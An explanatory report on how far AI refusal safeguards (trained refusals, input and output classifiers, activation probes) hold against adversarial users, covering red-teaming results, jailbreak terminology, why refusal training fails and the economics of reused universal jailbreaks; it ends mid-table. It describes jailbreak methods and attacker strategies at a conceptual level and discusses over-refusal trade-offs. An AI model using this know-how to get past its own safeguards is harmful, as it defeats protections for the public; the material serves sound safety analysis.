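# How Far AI Refusal Safeguards Can Be Trusted Against Adversarial Users

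## What are refusal-based safeguards, and what is an ordinary-use safety argument?

A refusal-based safeguard is any measure against the misuse of an AI system in which the model declines a dangerous request, or a filter around the model blocks the request or the answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists these measures as the most common safeguards against misuse. Developers need them because a large language model, a program that produces text, code or actions in response to written requests, can help both a student learning chemistry and someone who wants to hurt people.

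An ordinary-use safety argument is a case that a system's risk is acceptable, based on how the system behaves with typical users and requests. For example, a developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, tests it on a list of them, and publishes the share it handled safely. This is sensible evidence for many products, but it is less clear what it proves about adversarial users, who deliberately shape requests to get help that the safeguard should withhold.

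### One request, from the keyboard to the account

Suppose someone asks a chat service for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An input filter checks the request first. This filter is usually a classifier, an AI model used only to decide which requests may pass. If the classifier flags the request, the main model does not answer it.

Part of the filter can run inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text). The probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a separate language model. The system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the flagged request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an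 older and weaker model, so a blocked user may get a less capable answer instead of no answer.

If the filter misses the ransomware request, the model can still decline, because its developer has trained it to recognise and refuse such requests. It may also steer the conversation towards something else, such as protecting files against ransomware. If the model starts to comply, an output filter checks what it is writing and can cut the answer off. This check catches answers that look harmful even though the question seemed innocent.

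If all of this fails and the code reaches the user, the developer can still find the exchange afterwards in its logs. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable models for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* concedes that this rule creates real difficulties with customers. Once reviewers have found the misuse, the developer can warn the user or restrict or close the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same sequence for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, then offline detection and disruption of threats.

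The input filter, the model's own decision and the output filter are refusal-based safeguards. Log review and account closure are not, since they act after the user has received the answer. Closing an account may prevent further requests, but it can't take back ransomware the model has already provided. Some measures combine the two kinds. OpenAI sets the model to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk, so evidence of past behaviour affects what the model later refuses.

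In engineering, defence in depth means using several safeguards, chosen so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three miss the same requests because the same disguise works against each of them, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single safeguard.

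Two arrangements change the sequence above before any request arrives. Under trusted access, a developer gives verified users a less restricted model or setting than the public gets. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. The other arrangement is the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Its user runs the whole system and controls the safeguards, so the sequence exists only where the developer hosts the model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models and that users can switch off the filters.

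### The working vocabulary

The field's terms are easier to learn from a harmless example, such as a public library that runs a chatbot for readers and tells it never to give away the ending of a novel.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. In the library example, it is any way of asking that makes the chatbot reveal the murderer. A narrow jailbreak reveals the ending of one detective story but fails on the next, while a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them. "Universal" usually refers to only one domain, such as cyberattack or biology, and the same technique may be useless in another.

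The line between narrow and universal jailbreaks is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reserves "universal" for a prompt that unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has instead drafted a scale for breadth. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero if it works for only one specific action or target and can't be adapted. It gets the top score of three if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Working across two categories is much less than working on everything, so readers can't tell how broad a reported "universal jailbreak" is unless they know which definition the writer used.

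A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a filter blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. For example, a cautious librarian might forbid the chatbot to discuss the last third of any book, although most of those pages don't give away the ending. The chatbot would then refuse innocent questions about chapter twenty. Someone who coaxes it into discussing that chapter has bypassed the safeguard, even though no ending has leaked. Anthropic calls such cases minor jailbreaks, and said in June 2026 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then was minor. The company was judging its own product, and its judgement depends on where it had set the margin.

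A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A chapter-by-chapter summary of a book can help a teacher prepare a class, but it can also help someone spoil the book for the students. The standard example in computer security is a request to find flaws in a program's code. An owner who wants to repair the flaws and an intruder who wants to exploit them may word this request identically.

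Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a model gives a person beyond the tools already available. A chatbot that reveals a novel's ending gives no uplift if every study guide prints it, but a great deal if the novel is an unpublished manuscript. Anthropic makes the same point in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large advantage. The same output would give none today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

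Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. In a UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with access to frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is substantial uplift in writing protocols, but someone with a feasible protocol may still fail to carry out the experiment. Odds ratios also exaggerate differences in probability when success is common.

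Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. The library might pay two colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to get the chatbot to reveal endings. If they change their approach each time it refuses, they are carrying out an adaptive attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Professional exercises are larger. The firm Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1 spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests.

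### Who is asking

Safeguards meet very different people. The table sketches five of them; its entries are rough orders of size, not measurements.

| User | Aim | Skill | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Ordinary help; strays into a dangerous subject by accident | None needed | One message | None |
| Curious user | To see whether the safeguard will give way | Anything from none to exceptional | An evening, sometimes weeks | Little |
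| Novice with bad intent | Harm that he could not do alone | Low | Hours or days | A subscription |
| Expert criminal | Faster or cheaper crime | High in his own trade | Weeks, if it pays | Enough for several accounts and hired help |
| State group | Espionage or sabotage | Teams of specialists | Months or more | Rarely the constraint |

Unlike the careless user, the curious user is adversarial, even with no wish to harm anyone, and may be the most skilled person in the table. SecurityWeek reports that someone known online as Pliny the Liberator, who has a reputation for jailbreaks, claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions shortly after its release in June 2026. Whether or not that claim is true, open tinkering matters to everyone else because a novice can copy a published jailbreak they could never have devised.

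Breaking a system's safeguards can take much less time when a working technique is already public. The UK AI Security Institute tested two company-hosted systems released six months apart. Its testers broke the biological safeguards of one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. For the other, they had to develop a new technique, which took more than seven hours of expert work. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar, but a novice would not necessarily need far longer to use the technique once somebody had posted it.

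"Skill" also covers both knowledge of the harmful field, such as virology or network intrusion, and the ability to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to do what they should not. Anthropic's draft scale rightly scores these separately, because an expert biologist may be very bad at jailbreaking, and a skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the biology in an answer is correct.

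The same answer also gives different people different amounts of uplift. Anthropic builds this into its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 meets the lower threshold but not the higher. On that judgement, the model changes a novice's abilities most. A state group with its own laboratories gains less, though it is far better able to defeat the safeguard.

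### The argument from ordinary use

Written out in full, the ordinary-use safety argument has three premises:

1. The model refuses nearly all harmful test requests.
2. Real requests resemble the test requests.
3. A rare failure does little harm.

Therefore, the risk of offering the model is acceptable.

An ordinary-use safety argument, together with its evidence, is a simple safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The wording of the argument here is a reconstruction, but developers do publish evidence that bears on each premise. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic and OpenAI use filters and red teaming in addition to ordinary tests.

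For premise 1, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, 99.53% of the responses were harmless. Through the developer programming interface, with no standing instructions to the model, the figure was 94.67%. Both figures are for the model without the extra filters used in production. "Harmless" means that the response did not assist the harm, so safe redirections count as well as refusals.

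"Nearly all" is less accurate when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer rather than answering questions. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests in a test of 61 requests, each run ten times. That test also left out the additional protections in Anthropic's products.

Premise 2 depends on how a developer writes its test, and some developers do this carefully. For election misinformation, Anthropic assembled 600 requests, half harmful and half legitimate, from patterns it sees in real use. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. A test of this kind deserves more trust as a forecast of ordinary traffic than a list of requests that researchers invented.

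A closer look at the failures supports premise 3. Many of Fable 5.1's failures came from questions about illegal drugs. In one, the model declined to name a dose for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted such answers as failures because they gave procedural detail, though many of them discouraged drug use. The company similarly reasoned that some overly specific answers in its child-safety tests gave abusers no meaningful help, because protective literature already contains the same detail. These arguments concern particular failures and do not apply to a failure on, say, nerve agents.

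A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Expected harm is roughly

N × p × f × d,

where N is the number of requests, p the share of them that are harmful, f the rate at which the safeguard fails on harmful requests, and d the average damage from one failure. Premise 1 says that f is small in the test. Premise 2 permits the developer to use that same f for live traffic, and premise 3 keeps d low. Imagine a service with a million requests a day, one in a thousand of them harmful. At the claude.ai failure rate of 0.47%, about five harmful answers a day get out. At the bare interface's 5.33%, about 53 do. Whether five is tolerable depends entirely on d: five tactless diet tips are a defect to fix, and five usable weapon designs are a catastrophe.

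An ordinary-use safety argument is reasonable for a shop's returns assistant or a spelling tutor. Few users want anything dangerous from it, hardly anyone would gain from spending a week trying to break it, and a successful attacker would get only what a search engine already provides. Kettle manufacturers similarly test for spills and clumsy handling but not sabotage, and nobody considers them negligent. It would also be unreasonable to give a spelling tutor much stronger safeguards, because they can block harmless requests. Anthropic says that the wide safety margin on Fable 5 blocked many more benign requests than earlier launches had, and that it expected users to find this frustrating.

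Ordinary users are also the right people to study for some serious harms. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm is usually not trying to get around its safeguards; the danger is that it will give a harmful reply to an ordinary request. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 on claude.ai gave harmless responses to all single-message test requests in this area. That result is directly relevant to the people at risk, at least for short exchanges.

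An ordinary-use safety argument becomes unreliable when a single failure could do great damage and someone is willing to work to cause one. An attacker chooses requests because the safeguard fails on them, so its average performance on typical requests does not predict how it will perform on the attacker's. We therefore need to ask whether the three premises hold against an attacker and, where they do not, what else must be in place before the risk is acceptable.

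## How does an AI system refuse, and why can refusal be bypassed?

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text that includes chemistry, computer code and crime. At this stage, the model does not refuse anything. Refusal comes from later training, which changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An adversarial user therefore only has to find a request on which the later training fails, because the model has already learned dangerous information.

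### Training a model to decline

Refusal training usually starts with people or another model writing examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals and harmless requests with full answers. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more likely. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

Next, the developer collects preferences by having the model write several answers to the same request and a judge mark the best one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) names human preferences and feedback from other AI systems as the typical materials of safety training. The developer can use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores new answers. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the main model answers many requests and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.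 If refusing to write ransomware scores 0.9 and writing it scores 0.1, the model gradually learns to refuse. The model acquires a tendency rather than an explicit rule, and nobody can list exactly which requests that tendency covers.

OpenAI later developed deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers, and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The developer attaches the relevant policy to each request and tells a model to consult it. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model discards the examples whose answers break the policy. The developer then removes the policy from the requests and trains on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, reinforcement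 learning rewards the model for correct decisions.

### From refusing requests to limiting answers

Reasoning about a policy does not help much if the policy relies on the wrong criterion. Yuan and colleagues show this with two requests to o3 for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent from the request, but an adversarial user controls its wording.

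With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions, an approach based on whether the answer is safe rather than the request. The model answers harmless requests fully. On restricted subjects, it gives general guidance without the details that would make it usable for harm. Where even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match, and the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but someone who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal, even if they ask only for general information.

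The reward for each answer is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0. Its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might have h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe overview with useful alternatives might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. (These scores are invented.) The multiplication matters. If the developer added the two scores, the dangerous answer would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.2, so the model would lose little by being dangerous. Values of s between 0 and 1 also let the training punish a serious violation more than a minor one.

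To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They compared the two versions' answers to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Across their experiments, the remaining failures were also less severe. Ordinary users wrote most of the requests, so this is good evidence about them but weaker evidence about people who search for the model's mistakes. Safe completions reduce what a user gains by hiding their intent, but the model must still recognise that an answer is dangerous. The reward also scores one answer at a time, while someone building a weapon would probably need many.

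Later research has continued to improve what a model says when it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Filters trained on written rules

A filter can catch harmful content that the model itself fails to refuse. The best-documented design is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is built around a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals.

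Anthropic uses the rules to generate training data for the classifier. A model without refusal training writes requests in each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise this material, so that the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms. Another program generates new jailbreak attempts, and contractors supply harmless conversations. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

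Anthropic trains one classifier for the input and one for the output. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues report results for two systems that people often confuse. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44%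 of claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product.

The second system was practical to run. It increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. On automated attacks that included types missing from its training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5%. However, this system had faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming are evidence for the first system, which was too strict to use.

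Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of the red-teamers' requests. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and input and output filters together to 0.5%. Against these attackers, then, refusal training alone prevented about one success in eight, and the filters prevented nearly all the rest. The rates themselves are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary harmful requests, because the attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get them through, which made even the 16% low.

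Anthropic then let the public test another early version with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filters on the first question, and four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. A grading program also told them whether their answers were good enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of that feedback.

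So universal jailbreaks of this kind of filter exist, but they were expensive. At 50 hours, Anthropic's top reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. Most of the successful answers also contained less correct detail than an unguarded model's, though that gap partly reflects how the challenge was run, since participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. More importantly, Anthropic cautions that the filters it put into service are smaller than the ones in the challenge and aim to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to defeat.

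### Probes and the second generation of filters

In the original design, one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer, so they could miss answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the question. It was harder to defeat but cost 50% more to run.

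A cheap classifier checks every conversation first and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a stronger classifier, which saves money. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

They then made the first check almost free by using a probe on the model's internal activations. The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed a in order to write its answer, so the probe adds only one weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, which is roughly 20,000 times as many. During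 training they average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.

In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Defence in depth depends on independent layers, and this combination works better than two classifiers because the probe's scores overlap less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores do with each other.

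The table compares four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
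| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and credible. If the previous generation added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, as in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusal rate is smaller than in the headline comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the previous generation at 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals a day, some of them correct.

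The security gain is harder to judge from so few successes. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A rough calculation, treating each query as an independent chance of success, suggests they would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time if the final system were only as strong as the two-stage filter, and about 12% of the time if it were only as strong as the previous generation. The results are consistent with a real improvement but can't establish how large it is.

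According to a footnote in the same work, no participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is another reason for caution, because the programme's result depended partly on who took part.

### Why trained refusal fails

Researchers developed the main explanations in 2023 and 2024, using models that developers have since replaced. The success rates from that period are out of date, but the explanations still help show what each newer safeguard is meant to fix.

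Wei and colleagues proposed that helpfulness and harmlessness compete. A developer trains the same model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request where they conflict, so that refusing to avoid harm would go against the other two. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not remove this conflict, because a larger model trained towards the same goals would also have it.

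Their other explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than capability training. A model learns to understand many languages, formats and styles from its original training text, but its refusal examples include far fewer of them. It may therefore understand a request in a form unlike any refusal example. Scale can make this worse, because a more capable model understands more unusual inputs, and the developer has to extend the safety training to all of them.

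Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these two explanations on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from the developers' red teaming. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, without checking whether it was correct, so the figure measures how often the models failed to refuse, not how much their answers would help an attacker. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the gap between safety training and capability to explain newer failures.

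Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly changed the first words of a model's answer, so refusal was concentrated there. Once an answer had started to comply, the model tended to continue as if it had never had the training. Wei and colleagues had also noticed, a year earlier, that the habit of continuing text fluently works against a sudden change of direction. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples in which the model recovers and refuses partway through an answer.

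Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in the activations, roughly a pattern of numbers that is strong when the model is about to refuse. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Both changes require access to a model's internals, so the finding mainly concerns open-weight models. It also suggests why refusal can be fragile even after extensive safety training. The model may recognise many kinds of harm but still rely largely on this one pattern to decide whether to refuse.

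Later safeguards address these weaknesses unevenly. Reasoning over a policy gives the model a chance to notice a harmful request before it starts its answer. Safe-completion training reduces the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by rewarding useful answers that leave out the dangerous part. Output filters check the whole answer, so they can block harmful content even after the model has begun to comply.

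The gap in coverage is the hardest to close. Synthetic training examples in many forms narrow it, but a filter is also a trained model and has gaps of its own. Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since otherwise the model may be able to interpret input that the safeguard cannot. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted jailbreaks better, which supports this argument, but small filters cost less to run. A probe may avoid part of this trade-off because it uses the protected model's own activations.

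Developers also train models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, which was trained against such an attacker, resisted attacks better than GPT-5.1 in every evaluation. Much of that evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. Resisting these instructions is a different task from refusing a user's harmful request, although similar training may help with both.

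None of these changes has made refusal reliable against a determined attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that experts and attack programs can still consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

### Do more capable models refuse more robustly?

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) found only a weak positive relationship between models' resistance to attack and their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute, says that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to solve the problem by seeing through disguised requests and refusing them.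 This might happen if the remaining failures came from a lack of understanding.

Davies attributes the large gains to effort and investment, such as separate filters and targeted training. The time the institute needed to find a jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two systems released six months apart, a far larger change than the trend with capability. He also reports that his team jailbroke one model in about five hours on biological misuse but in about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Capability cannot explain that difference, because the model was the same, but its developer had protected it much more heavily against biological misuse.

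Davies's data came from a competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by the same two organisations, with 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. It also finds only a limited link between robustness and capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack, while o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities and very different robustness.

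Two later studies found correlations of similar size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models and found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and attack success rate. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and found −0.28 with a different capability test. In both studies, attacks succeeded somewhat less often on more capable models. Both measured prompt injection, and the 2025 competition mixed it with direct requests, so none of them isolates refusal of a user's own harmful request. In the competition, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%.

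These samples are too small to rule out an effect of capability. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. There is some sign of an effect among one company's models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for the largest, Opus 4.5. But these models share a training method, and the company may also spend more on protecting its best model. Across companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same GPQA score, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

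A buyer or regulator can't infer a model's resistance to jailbreaks from its intelligence or version number. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then lost most of that gain in Fable 5.1. Capability does make a successful jailbreak more harmful, because a more capable model gives the attacker more useful help.

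## When does evidence from ordinary users stop supporting a claim of safety?

A test on typical requests measures an average. Let q(x) be the share of ordinary harmful requests that take the form x, and f(x) the chance that the safeguard fails on that form. The test then estimates

F = Σ q(x) f(x),

which is the failure rate across all forms, with the common ones counting most. An adversarial user looks for a form with a high f(x), however rare it is among ordinary users, and then keeps using it. The failure rate that matters to this person is close to the highest value of f, which can be far above the average.

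A safeguard might handle 9,990 of 10,000 forms of request perfectly and always fail on the other ten. If ordinary users send every form equally often, the developer measures a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who has found one of the ten gets harmful help every time. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand tries on every form would have the same average, but an attacker would gain nothing by searching for a weak form. The average alone therefore doesn't show which kind of safeguard a developer has. Even if the developer of the first safeguard fixes nine of the ten weak forms, lowering the average to 0.01%, an attacker who knows the tenth still succeeds every time.

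Real systems have had such weak points. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards would have. For someone who has such a jailbreak, f is close to 1, whatever the system's record with ordinary users. The institute also found that safeguards could be uneven within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

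### What persistence is worth

Even an attacker with no idea where the weak points are can benefit from trying repeatedly. Let p now stand for the chance that one attempt succeeds. (In the earlier formula for expected harm, p was the share of requests that are harmful.) One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

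1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1%, 100 attempts give a 10% chance of success, 1,000 give 63% and 5,000 give over 99%. The chance passes 50% at the 693rd attempt. With p = 0.01%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a small one for a program, which can make 5,000 attempts in about 42 minutes at two requests a second. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) records a hacking group working at several operations per second, although those were steps in its intrusions rather than attempts to get past a refusal.

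The formula also applies when many people each try once. If 5,000 people do, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same 99%, and that person can tell the others.

These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which real attempts often don't. Suppose the safeguard never fails on 90% of harmful aims and fails 1% of the time on the remaining 10%. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but someone who picks one aim at random and tries it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of success, not 63%, because the safeguard always blocks most aims. More attempts at the same aim would hardly help. This protects less against attackers who can change their aim. A criminal willing to break into any company can switch to a different target or method, while someone who wants one particular pathogen has fewer alternatives.

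Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns about the safeguard from each refusal, so p may rise from one attempt to the next. The attacker's true chance of success may therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, but the formula still shows why a small p is weak reassurance when n can be large.

Account bans limit n. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads the developer to ban the account with probability b. The chance that success comes before the ban is

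p / (p + b).

With p = 0.1% and b = 5%, this is about 2% per account, down from 63%. However, an attacker who can open 50 accounts can bring the overall probability back to 63%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get another account.

Several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggest that determined users can get around bans fairly easily. In May 2026, the company banned every account it could link to a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models from countries it does not serve. The operator was back within days. A political activist used stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to the model. The activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owners, and the campaign ran for a month. A ban also applies at only one company, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes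 attackers who use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

### The cost of a reused jailbreak

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak pays for the search only once. If the search costs C and people then use the jailbreak for k requests, each request costs

C / k,

plus the small price of the request itself. For the better defended of the two systems it compared, the UK AI Security Institute needed a little over seven hours of expert work. At $520 an hour, the rate implied by the top reward in Anthropic's public challenge, C is about $3,640. Used for ten requests, the jailbreak costs $364 each time. Used for 10,000, it costs 36 cents. A narrow jailbreak is more expensive per use because k stays small.

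C can also be much lower than this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research involving one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

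Since k counts everyone's requests, sharing instructions for bypassing AI safeguards increases it. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek news article, reports on an Al Jazeera investigation into supporters of Islamic State. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, got into a forum whose members were exchanging such instructions. A member who follows them contributes nothing to C.

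The number k usually stops growing when the developer fixes the jailbreak, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually do once they know about it. If attackers use the jailbreak r times a day and the developer takes T days to find and fix it, then k = r × T, and each use costs C / (r × T). So a developer can raise the attacker's cost per use by making jailbreaks harder to find or by fixing them sooner, and halving T raises it as much as doubling C. But T can be long even when somebody reports the problem. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. For an open-weight model, T has no limit, since the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

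An ordinary-use test measures how often the safeguard fails before anyone has searched for a jailbreak, and it supplies neither C nor T. The measurement becomes less relevant each time someone uses a known jailbreak.

### Seven conditions that weaken the argument

The ordinary-use safety argument has three premises: (1) the model refuses nearly all harmful test requests, (2) real requests resemble the test requests, and (3) a rare failure does little harm. The table lists the circumstances that weaken the argument and the premise each one breaks.

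| Condition | Premise | Why the premise breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives help that is unavailable elsewhere | 3 | A failure adds to what the attacker can do |
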